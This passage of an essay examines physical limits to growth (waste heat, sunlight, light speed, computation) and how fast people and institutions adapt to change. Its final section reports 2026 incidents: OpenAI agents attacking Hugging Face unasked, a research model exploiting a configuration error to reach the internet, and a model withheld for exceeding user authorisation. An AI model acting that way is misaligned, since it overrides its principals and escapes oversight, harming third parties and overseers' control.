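| 2100 | 140 terawatts | 0.07 °C |
| 2200 | 1,400 terawatts | 0.7 °C |
| 2300 | 14,000 terawatts | 7 °C |
| 2400 | 140,000 terawatts | 54 °C |
| 2428 | 267,000 terawatts | 85 °C (water boils) |

Waste heat now amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. It would still be much the smaller of the two in 2100, but by about 2200 it would match today's greenhouse figure and soon dominate.

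The planet would become uninhabitable before its average temperature reached boiling point. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use two lower thresholds. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and at an average temperature of about 42 °C the planet could begin to lose its water to space. By their equations, energy use would reach these thresholds at roughly 10,000 and 88,000 terawatts. Starting from 20 terawatts, that would take about 270 and 360 years at 2.3 percent annual growth, or about 630 and 840 years at 1 percent.

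*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) gives a third estimate, based on when growth would trigger a runaway greenhouse, in which water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans eventually boil away. Climate models disagree about whether this would take 10 percent more sunlight or more than 21 percent. At 2.3 percent growth, it would happen in roughly three centuries in either case, and the two dates are only about thirty years apart.

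Engineers could postpone these dates, but each remedy works only once. If machines released a tenth of the heat for the same energy use, growth at 2.3 percent a year would cancel the gain in a century. Shades in space could block sunlight to offset human heat. Blocking all of it, which would leave the Earth dark, would delay the boiling date in Murphy's formula by only 17 years and the runaway greenhouse by about 75 to 105 years.

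Solar power is a partial exception, since the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway. Panels still add heat because they absorb light that the ground would have reflected, but Balbi and Lingam calculate that they add at most about 30 percent as much as fossil or nuclear power would. By their equations, perfect panels covering the entire planet would warm it by about 27 °C. Panels on the ground also can't collect more sunlight than reaches the Earth, so energy use that grew at 2.3 percent a year would need all of it in about 400 years. Growth on Earth therefore ends within a few centuries with either source.

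### The industrial explosion

All these dates assume ordinary growth. A technological singularity would bring them forward only if it sped up physical production as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it probably would. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, try to estimate how fast production could grow once robots build the factories that build more robots. They expect three stages:

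- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch people work through cameras and microphones and tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output rises about tenfold. Workers become twice as productive, better management adds a factor of three, and people who have lost office jobs double the manual workforce.
- **Autonomous factories.** Robots replace human workers. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as all the factories together can make everything they contain.
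- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things atom by atom. Small machines can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

They estimate the first doubling time of the robot population in two ways. The first uses the time factories take to produce output equal to their own value. American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (the note has "billions", apparently a slip that does not affect the ratio). This implies a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten to a year or less because AI systems would run the factories better.

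The second is an estimate of how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because the robots would also have to build new factories. They then halve it because AI would replace the people who now design and manage production. They settle on about a year, although their appendix says "a few years" in one place. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

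After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double faster. Industries usually cut costs as they gain experience, and if robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Judging by other industries, they expect the population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. They suggest doubling times of days or weeks as an upper limit on speed, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

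The Earth's energy supply would eventually stop the robot population from growing. If robots could use 5 percent of incoming sunlight, or about 10,000 terawatts, and each used 100 watts, as a human body does, the Earth could support 100 trillion of them, about 12,000 for every living person. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when this estimate was made, so the population would have to double about thirty times. At one doubling a year, this would take thirty years. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and no doubling took less than a week, it would take about five years. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, it would take less than eight years.

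These estimates extend cost trends far beyond the observed range. Davidson and Hadshar admit that one type of equipment whose cost fell slowly could hold back everything else. They doubt that raw materials would do so, because people have always found substitutes or better ways of mining, though they have never had to do so this quickly. Still, in Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-sustaining growth may be stronger for physical industry than for software, since factories that copy themselves need no new ideas to keep growing exponentially.

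### Thirteen doublings to the sunlight limit

The next table shows how long energy use would take to reach three levels from 20 terawatts. The last column assumes collectors in space.

| Growth of energy use | Level that warms the Earth by 6 °C (10,000 terawatts) | All the sunlight the Earth absorbs (120,000 terawatts) | The Sun's entire output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 270 years | 380 years | 1,330 years |
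| 10% a year | 66 years | 91 years | 321 years |
| Doubling every year | 9 years | 12.6 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every month | 9 months | 13 months | 3.7 years |

The starting values are sound. Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for energy use, 633 exajoules a year, equals 20.1 terawatts, and Balbi and Lingam's figure for 2022 is 20.5 terawatts. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives a slightly higher figure of 23 terawatts. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight and reflects 30 percent, which leaves about 121,000. If today's energy use is between Murphy's 18 terawatts and 23, annual doubling reaches the sunlight limit in 12.3 to 12.7 years. A factor-of-two error in any input would move the date by only one year.

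The assumption that total energy use doubles every year is much less certain. A hundred thousand robots at 100 watts each use 10 megawatts, about a two-millionth of the world total. Robots could double in number for years before noticeably changing world energy use, so the 12.6-year period would begin only once robots and their factories accounted for most of that use.

Nothing like this has begun. Nachtrieb and Smith report that AI's electricity use has recently grown by 15 percent a year, but it was only 1.5 percent of the world total in 2024. Their data appear to cover data centres as a whole. Growth at that rate adds about 0.2 percent a year to the world's electricity use. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, although the growth rates they cite imply the late 2050s.

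### Beyond the Earth

As Abbot and Malani point out, heat released in space does not warm the Earth, so moving industry off the planet would avoid the waste-heat limit. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts. A swarm of orbiting collectors that caught all of this light would allow energy use to double another 31 times, which would take 31 years at one doubling per year.

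Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* extends the argument to matter. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it becomes about 3 × 10^70 times as large. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier version of the argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that if output doubles every fifteen years, it grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

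Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20 years. These periods are overestimates, because the calculation assumes that the economy can use every atom in the galaxy from the start. In 250 years, even a ship moving at the speed of light could travel only 250 light-years.

The speed of light limits growth much sooner than the number of atoms does. Suppose people expand in every direction at light speed c. After t years they can have reached a sphere of radius ct, with volume (4/3)π(ct)³. If matter and energy are spread fairly evenly, the resources R within reach grow as the cube of time:

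R = k·t³

The rate of change is 3k·t². Dividing by R gives the growth rate, 3/t, which falls steadily however advanced the technology becomes.

| Years since expansion began | Highest possible growth rate | Time until resources double again |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% a year | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% a year | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% a year | 2,600 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith derive the same rule by starting with a constant growth rate r, which requires the edge of a settled sphere of radius X to move outward at speed rX/3. This speed reaches the speed of light, c, when X = 3c/r. Growth at 2.3 percent a year could continue until the sphere had a radius of 130 light-years. If resources doubled every year, growth could continue only until the radius reached 4.3 light-years, slightly more than the distance to the nearest star.

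The limit applies to the growth rate. Expansion at light speed would still accelerate, because the amount added each year could keep rising as the square of time. In practice, expansion would be slower. Balbi and Lingam note that a trip to a neighbouring star would take around 100,000 years with today's chemical rockets. The galaxy is also a thin disc, so once settlers reached its upper and lower faces, their resources would grow only as the square of time and the growth rate would fall as 2/t.

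### Limits to computation

A civilisation could do much more with the same energy if its computers became more efficient. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a lower limit on the energy that ordinary computing needs. When a computer erases one bit of information, it has to release heat of at least

E = kT·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia Blackwell processor performs roughly 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit calculations per second on about 1,000 watts, or 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. That is enough for about 170 million erasures at Landauer's limit. A sixteen-bit calculation involves a thousand or more elementary logic steps, so today's chips use very roughly 100,000 times the minimum energy per step.

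Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so a computer nearly as cold as deep space could use about a hundredth of the energy it would need at room temperature, if it could get rid of its heat. The limit also applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one that does.

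Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, a physical system with energy E takes at least h/4E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where h is Planck's constant. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) cites the result for a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy, which is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. If a Blackwell processor and its packaging weigh about a kilogram, this is about 35 orders of magnitude faster than the processor, or about 32 if each of the processor's calculations counts as a thousand steps. But matter in that state would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so the figure is a poor guide to what engineers could build.

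Ordinary matter has a much lower limit. Sandberg explains that above about 10^15 changes of state per second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds and the computer falls apart. He estimates that present switching speeds are about 100,000 times slower than this. Signals already travel at close to the speed of light, and light takes about 43 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter. In that time, a 3-gigahertz processor completes more than 100 million cycles. Faster computers therefore have to be smaller, or their distant parts will spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another.

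The gains from better algorithms are harder to put a limit on. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, a method for analysing signals that cut the work for N data points from about N² steps to about N·log N, a saving of roughly 50,000-fold for a million points. Some tasks have a proven minimum number of steps, but Sandberg notes that people can often replace such a task with an easier one that serves the same purpose.

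### Growth in value without more resources

Most of these calculations estimate limits on energy, matter or computing operations, but economic growth is growth in value, which need not require more of any of them. Karnofsky discusses this objection in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, after some readers told him that growing creativity could keep improving life without using ever more material.

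Abbot and Malani describe two ways this can happen. People can get more from the same resources, as when builders add storeys to a house or television lets millions watch a match played on one field. They can also switch their spending to things that need fewer resources. The two researchers then break down the growth in world energy use between 1965 and 2020:

growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

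2.07% = 1.54% + 1.73% − 1.20%

If population and energy use had both stayed constant while efficiency improved at this rate, income per person could still have grown by 1.2 percent a year, more than two-thirds of its actual rate. In a more detailed model, Abbot and Malani find that waste heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible assumptions they use. They interpret "never" as at least a thousand years.

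Sustaining this would require output per unit of energy to rise 1.2 percent a year, which compounds to 3.3-fold in a century and about 150,000-fold in a thousand years. Murphy observes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Most of the later growth would therefore have to come from services whose value depends little on energy.

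Murphy argues that unlimited economic growth with a fixed supply of physical goods leads to an absurd result. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and total output keeps growing tenfold each century. After 100 years, physical goods are 5 percent of the economy, and after 200 years they are 0.5 percent. Food, energy and materials become almost free, although everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could afford to buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the physical share must eventually stop falling, and that total output then stops growing too.

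How much growth this allows depends on where the share stops falling. The economy only doubles if the share falls from 50 percent to 25, as in Murphy's illustration, but grows fiftyfold if it falls to 1 percent. Murphy calls his figure arbitrary, and history suggests the share of an essential good can fall very far. Farming's share of output has dropped towards zero in rich countries without anyone buying up all the food. But farmers also produced more food over that time, so the example does not show what would happen with a fixed supply.

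Jones and Tonetti's formula for essential tasks makes the disagreement more precise. If physical goods and services are poor substitutes (an elasticity below 1), a fixed supply of physical goods limits total output, however many services people produce. If they are good substitutes, output has no such limit. Abbot and Malani argue that people have often replaced scarce resources with plentiful ones. That supports the idea that one resource can replace another, but it is weaker evidence that entertainment or advice can replace resources in general.

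It is also unclear whether AI can raise output while total energy use falls. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that it could, but acknowledges the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Data centres have followed this pattern so far, as their electricity use has kept growing even though each calculation needs far less energy than it used to. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) criticises the habit of treating digital technology as if it used no materials.

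The atoms argument is less conclusive than the energy calculations because counting atoms can't rule out an arrangement of them worth 10^70 times today's economy. Sandberg's one-kilogram computer could store about 10^31 bits, so it would have 2^(10^31) possible states, vastly more than 10^70. Karnofsky himself calls such an economy imaginable, but thinks it would require a far more radical transformation than anything in human history. It is also unclear what "10^70 times as valuable" would mean to the people living in that economy.

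### The room left for a burst

Physical growth cannot continue forever, whether its percentage rate is constant or rising, but the limits are far above the present level. World energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, or just under five doublings. It could double nine more times before waste heat from fossil or nuclear sources warmed the Earth by 6 °C. That is almost twice as many doublings as the industrial era has produced, but at one doubling a year they would take only nine years.

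Computing has much more room to grow. Data centres now draw roughly 50 gigawatts. If they drew 10,000 terawatts and came close to Landauer's limit at room temperature, they could do about 20 billion times as much computing as today. That is 34 doublings, or 17 years of growth if computing doubled every six months. Nobody knows whether engineers could build such machines, or whether anyone would want to devote the planet's energy to them.

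These ceilings therefore allow the kind of singularity that Kurzweil or Good described. Karnofsky thinks an explosion that quickly reaches the limits is more likely than a gradual slowdown far below them. Physical limits don't settle whether he is right, because a ceiling on the level does not determine how fast growth approaches it, and faster growth only uses up the remaining doublings sooner.

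## How fast people and institutions can adapt

Limits on energy and matter would still allow years of very fast growth. The pace at which people adapt might limit growth sooner, if they need time to learn skills, change laws and reorganise their work, and if technology cannot advance without them. Russell's forecast of breakdown depends partly on this idea, which sociologists had discussed for almost a century before him.

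### Cultural lag, future shock and social acceleration

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He observed that machines and other material things usually change before the laws, customs and beliefs that govern their use. One of his examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870, American factories were injuring large numbers of workers, who could get money only by suing their employer and proving negligence. Most states did not pass workers' compensation laws until the 1910s. The delay ruined many injured workers and their families, but factory owners kept buying machines throughout it.

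In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that people have a limited capacity to adapt, and that too much change too quickly makes them ill and impairs their decisions. His main evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who had scored 43 life events by how much adjustment each one requires. The death of a spouse scores 100, marriage 50, moving house 20 and a holiday 13. Pleasant events count too, so the scale measures change in general, not only misfortune.

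Navy researchers used this method on more than 2,500 sailors before a six-month voyage and then counted their illnesses at sea. Toffler reported that the 10 percent of men who had been through the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent who had been through the least. The published correlation between life changes and illness was only 0.118, so life changes accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in illness. Both figures can be right, because comparing the two extremes leaves out the 80 percent of sailors in between.

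In 1975, Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer found that undesirable events were associated with mental distress, while desirable ones hardly were. In a 1991 experiment, Sheldon Cohen, David Tyrrell and Andrew Smith put cold viruses into the noses of 394 healthy volunteers. About 27 percent of the least stressed group developed a cold, compared with 47 percent of the most stressed. The stress measure combined bad events with feelings of being unable to cope. Stress can therefore make people ill, but there is little evidence that each person can handle only a fixed amount of change, whatever its kind. Nobody has measured such a limit for a whole society either.

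The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (2005), separates three things that Toffler treated as one: faster technology, faster change in institutions such as work and family, and a faster pace of daily life. Rosa argues that daily life speeds up despite time-saving technology because people increase the amount they do by a larger factor than technology shortens each task. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter, but people write four times as many emails as they did letters, they spend twice as long on correspondence.

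Rosa also compares the speed of social change with the length of a generation. In early modern Europe, occupations and family structures typically lasted for several generations. In the industrial era they changed from one generation to the next, and now they often change several times within one working life. He thinks democratic politics can no longer keep up with the economy, because deliberation takes as long as ever. He also argues that modern societies need constant growth and innovation just to maintain jobs, pensions and public services. If he is right, people who feel overwhelmed can't easily slow down, because slowing down would also cause strain.

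### Learning and generational turnover

Adjustment takes time for several reasons, and pressure can shorten some of these delays more than others. One reason is that adults with a trade and a mortgage often don't retrain when their occupation declines, so society adjusts as younger people choose other work.

Erasmatazz's *Capacity for Change* (2025) argues that genetic adaptation to a major change takes tens of thousands of generations and cultural adaptation only a handful, or about a century, so societies could not adapt to major changes that arrive faster than that. The essay includes no measurements of cultural adaptation, and some societies have adapted faster. Farming employed more than 60 percent of South Korean workers in the early 1960s and only about 10 percent by 2000. But South Koreans were adopting technologies and institutions that other countries had already tried, which is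 presumably easier than adapting to something new.

The best-measured case is the rise in Chinese exports to the United States after 1990, which economists call the China shock. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American regions whose factories made goods that China began to export with regions whose factories did not. Their 2016 review, *The China Shock*, reported that wages and employment in the exposed regions stayed depressed for at least a decade, although standard theory predicted that displaced workers would soon move to other industries or places. Import competition levelled off around 2010, but in 2021 the three economists reported that the damage was still present in 2019.

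*Places versus People*, a 2025 study by the same three with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, followed individual workers. Total employment in the exposed regions had more than recovered by 2019, although the share of residents with jobs had not. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care and retail. They went largely to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the shock began, and few former factory workers took them. The regions had adapted mainly by replacing their workforce, so their employment totals showed a recovery that the people originally affected did not share.

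### Decision cycles

Courts, regulators and companies follow procedures that take time even when everyone involved learns quickly. Oracle sued Google in 2010 for using parts of the programming language Java in the Android phone system, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2021. By then billions of devices ran Android. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released between those dates, so legislators had to add rules for a kind of AI model that the original draft barely covered.

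Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Some of this slowness has a purpose. Sandberg describes societies as layered, with slowly changing constitutions underneath laws, policies, norms and fashions. The slow layers let people observe and control the fast ones. If the layers lose contact with each other, people only appear to have control. He suggests this contributed to the financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial products.

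Institutions can move faster in an emergency. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas vaccines had usually taken around a decade. Developers ran several stages at once, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Decision cycles therefore depend partly on how much people are willing to pay, but money does much less to shorten the time a fifty-year-old needs to learn a new trade.

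### How technologies spread

A technology also has to spread through an economy, which can take decades even if nobody resists it. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the standard study of this. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920.

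In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and spread them over a single floor. This layout required a new building, and many owners waited until the old one wore out. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's power station opened, to the spread of electric motors.

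In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data that span two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but countries took up computers and the internet far sooner than they had taken up steamships and railways. These lags measure only when a country begins to use a technology, and reaching most of its people and businesses takes longer.

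### AI adoption

People adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. In a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 said they used it in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, and about 55 percent said so a year later. But people used it in a much smaller share of all working hours, roughly 4 percent in late 2024 and just under 6 percent in August 2025.

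Businesses reported lower adoption. In the United States Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from about 4 percent in late 2023 to about 9 percent in mid-2025. When the bureau later asked about AI in any business function, the share was close to 18 percent. The broader wording roughly doubled the figure, as two years of growth had, and neither question measures how much a firm relies on AI.

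Sales, however, have grown quickly. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This roughly tenfold yearly growth may reflect demand from a few heavy users, such as software companies, more than adoption across the economy.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and diffusion, in which people and organisations start to use the products and change their work to suit them. AI methods can improve quickly while diffusion continues at its usual pace, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

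They think diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test each new tool on their own patients before relying on it.

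In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel objects that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that AI models can't yet do the job. He argues that a new AI worker should be easier to take on than a new employee. It can read a company's files within minutes, share what other copies have learned, and be as reliable as the copy the company has already tested. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages despite the trouble of hiring people. If AI systems could replace those workers, Patel argues, companies would find a way to use them.

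Amodei defended a position between the two. He said individual developers and start-ups adopt Anthropic's programming tool many months before a large food company does, although it is equally easy for both to install. The large company first has to get it past its lawyers and its security and compliance staff. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example concerns delays of months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, so much of the disagreement is about how far the history of electricity applies. A firm that buys an AI subscription doesn't have to wait for buildings to wear out, as factory owners did, but it may also have to redesign its work before it benefits.

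The argument from diffusion has a more serious gap, because some effects of AI do not require anyone else to adopt it. A laboratory can use its own AI models to speed up the research feedback loop even if it has no outside customers. A cyberattack can harm people who have never adopted the AI used to carry it out. The speed of diffusion may well determine how fast productivity grows in hospitals and food companies, yet have little influence on AI research or cyberattacks.

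### A backlog of change

Suppose people can absorb one unit of change a year. Change also begins at one unit a year, but its rate doubles every five years. By year t, (5/ln 2) × (2^(t/5) − 1) units of change have arrived. After ten years this comes to about 21.6 units, of which people have absorbed 10. If all change then stopped, they would need another 11.6 years to catch up.

| Year | Change that has arrived | Change absorbed | Years needed to catch up | How out of date people are |
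|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 21.6 | 10 | 11.6 | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 108.2 | 20 | 88.2 | 10.4 years |
| 30 | 454.5 | 30 | 424.5 | 18.2 years |

The last column gives the year when the change that people have now absorbed first arrived. In year 10, they are adjusted to the world of about year 6.3, a lag of only about 3.7 years. The next column to the left looks much worse because so much of the change is recent. A survey that measured the age of people's habits and laws would therefore understate the backlog.

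The backlog keeps growing even if acceleration ends. If change continued at its year-10 rate of four units a year and people could absorb only one, they would fall another three units behind every year. The backlog stops growing only if the rate of change is no higher than the rate at which people can absorb it.

The example's assumptions also exaggerate the problem. People don't have to absorb every change, since they can skip one generation of a technology and learn the next. carlosd adds in *Exponential yet manageable* that people can benefit from many improvements without having to adapt. Faster shipping and faster computers, for example, make familiar activities quicker. Companies design products to suit their customers' habits, and using an invention takes far less effort than making it. People also adjust to small changes without noticing, as when they climb an unfamiliar staircase.

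This weakens the idea that billions of people must be in a permanent state of future shock. But even if half of all change required no effort, the backlog in the example would be delayed by only five years, because the demanding half would reach one unit a year in year 5 and keep doubling. The easy changes are also mostly products. An easy-to-use AI model may still put someone out of work, and finding another job can be as hard as it was for the factory workers in Autor's data.

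The capacity to adapt can also grow. The shrinking lags that Comin and Hobijn found suggest that it has, and AI could help further by teaching skills, translating documents or explaining new laws to the people they affect. But to prevent a backlog in the example, capacity would have to double every five years, as change does. If it doubled every ten years, people would still be 7.2 units behind after ten years instead of 11.6, and 65 units behind after twenty instead of 88.

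Erasmatazz doubts that any system will develop much spare capacity, because maintaining it takes resources. An electricity company in Nevada would not pay for tsunami walls around a nuclear plant, and evolution does not preserve abilities that an animal never needs. The argument is weaker for people, who can foresee some dangers and pay in advance for fire brigades and flood defences. It applies better to competing companies, since one that spends heavily on preparing for rare events may lose business to one that does not.

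### Whether strain slows change or only does harm

A backlog does not always slow change. If a new drug cannot go on sale until a regulator has reviewed it, the regulator's capacity limits how many drugs arrive. But the pace of industrialisation in Ogburn's example did not depend on whether injured workers received compensation, and Chinese exports did not depend on American factory workers finding new jobs. In those cases, the adaptation limit determined how much harm the change did but had little effect on its pace.

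People who struggle to adapt limit the pace of change only when that change has to pass through them. By Amdahl's law, a slow step limits the speed of the whole process if it can't be avoided, but fast systems can often bypass people. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with each other. Engineers already design software to make as few requests as possible to its slow parts.

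Financial markets became too fast for human traders within about a decade. Electronic trades took seconds around 2000 and milliseconds by 2010, and by some estimates a one-millisecond advantage was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trading firms let programs trade without human involvement rather than slow down. The speed created new risks. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Programs had apparently treated the tweet as current news, and checking it would have taken too long.

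Sandberg describes two gaps that open when machines get faster and people do not. One is between a process and the people or devices that control it, and the other is between machines and human deliberation about their goals. A controller that is slightly too slow can be worse than none because it reacts to conditions that have already changed, like a helmsman who keeps turning the wheel too late and swings the boat from side to side. Sandberg also notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves time for a telephone call, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

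Automatic controls can narrow the first gap. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, without waiting for anyone's decision. These work only for dangers that somebody described in advance, and Sandberg warns that they can create a false sense of security. Officials could also speed up government by letting software handle routine permits, but citizens might then be unable to find out why the software rejected their applications. The second gap is harder to close, because people need time to discuss and decide what they want as a society.

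Total change could keep accelerating even if only a small part of it were unrestricted. Suppose nine-tenths of all change has to wait for people and stays at a constant rate, while the remaining tenth can bypass them and doubles every five years. After about 17 years, that part alone would bring as much change each year as everything did at the start. The human limit would still restrain change in some areas, perhaps medicine and the courts, but to cap the overall rate, people would have to deliberately extend that limit to the rest.

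### Societies as regulators of their own change

Modis believes that society acts as a kind of super-organism, keeping runaway trends in check without planning to, and often before governments act. In his first example, road deaths in the United States rose steeply with the spread of the car until the mid-1920s, then fluctuated around 24 a year per 100,000 people for some sixty years, despite enormous changes in the number of cars, their speed and the laws. Deaths rose above that level in the 1960s, and Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety followed. Modis thinks somebody else would have led the campaign if Nader had not.

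The number of cars kept growing, so even on Modis's account American society limited the harm and not the growth. The level of 24 was not a natural balance either. Deaths per 100,000 people fell by about half between 1980 and 2019. Modis attributes the decline to people flying instead of driving, but Americans drove about twice as many miles in 2019 as in 1980. Safer cars and roads and stricter drunk-driving laws are a better explanation. He interprets AIDS similarly, as a disease that "subconscious collective concern" kept at about 2 percent of deaths before effective drugs existed. He does not say how such a concern would work, and the same explanation could be given for almost any epidemic that levelled off.

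Nuclear energy is a better example of slowing. Modis finds that nuclear power gained market share in the 1970s much faster than coal, oil and gas had at the same stage. He suspects that growing too fast caused accidents, which provoked the opposition that slowed it down. Whether or not he is right, public opposition and stricter regulation helped hold back the technology for decades. But nuclear plants are large, few and expensive, and a company can't build one in secret or without a licence.

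The China shock shows how late such a reaction can come. The American government imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, about eight years after the growth in import competition had levelled off. The strain had led to a political response, but too late to spare the workers it was supposed to help. If the rate of change doubled every five years, then after an eight-year delay change would be about three times as fast as when it provoked the response.

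### Pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether AI companies could deliberately slow down. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. According to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI then paused training on its most capable model for just over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

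OpenAI halted training a second time in September, when an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI cut off its frontier models from the internet. In late September, OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

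In these cases, developers slowed down when they could no longer supervise their systems, and they reacted within days or weeks rather than decades. So there is a feedback through which people's limited ability to adapt can slow development. But the slowdown was brief, and the company resumed once it had dealt with the immediate fault.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought even one or two extra years before models reach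 critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. The September essay links to an open letter with the same slogan, *Pacing the Frontier*.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should be slower. Others disagreed, for different reasons. President Trump's view was that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The Trump adviser David Sacks asked why companies needed a law to stop them from building superintelligence when they could agree not to build it (Huang and Isaac, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*). Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed limits that the leading laboratories would negotiate among themselves, because he feared such limits could protect their commercial advantage.

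One answer to Sacks's question is that any company slowing down alone takes all the losses, while its rivals may gain. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), the investor Gene Munster calls this a prisoner's dilemma and expects only a slight slowdown, which he compares to going from 200 miles an hour to 195. Sandberg described the same incentive in 2018, arguing that going faster than is otherwise efficient can be rational when the fastest competitor takes most of the rewards. A binding law would remove this problem among American companies, but it would not apply to Chinese ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, does not think companies need a common slowdown, since they already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He cites Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

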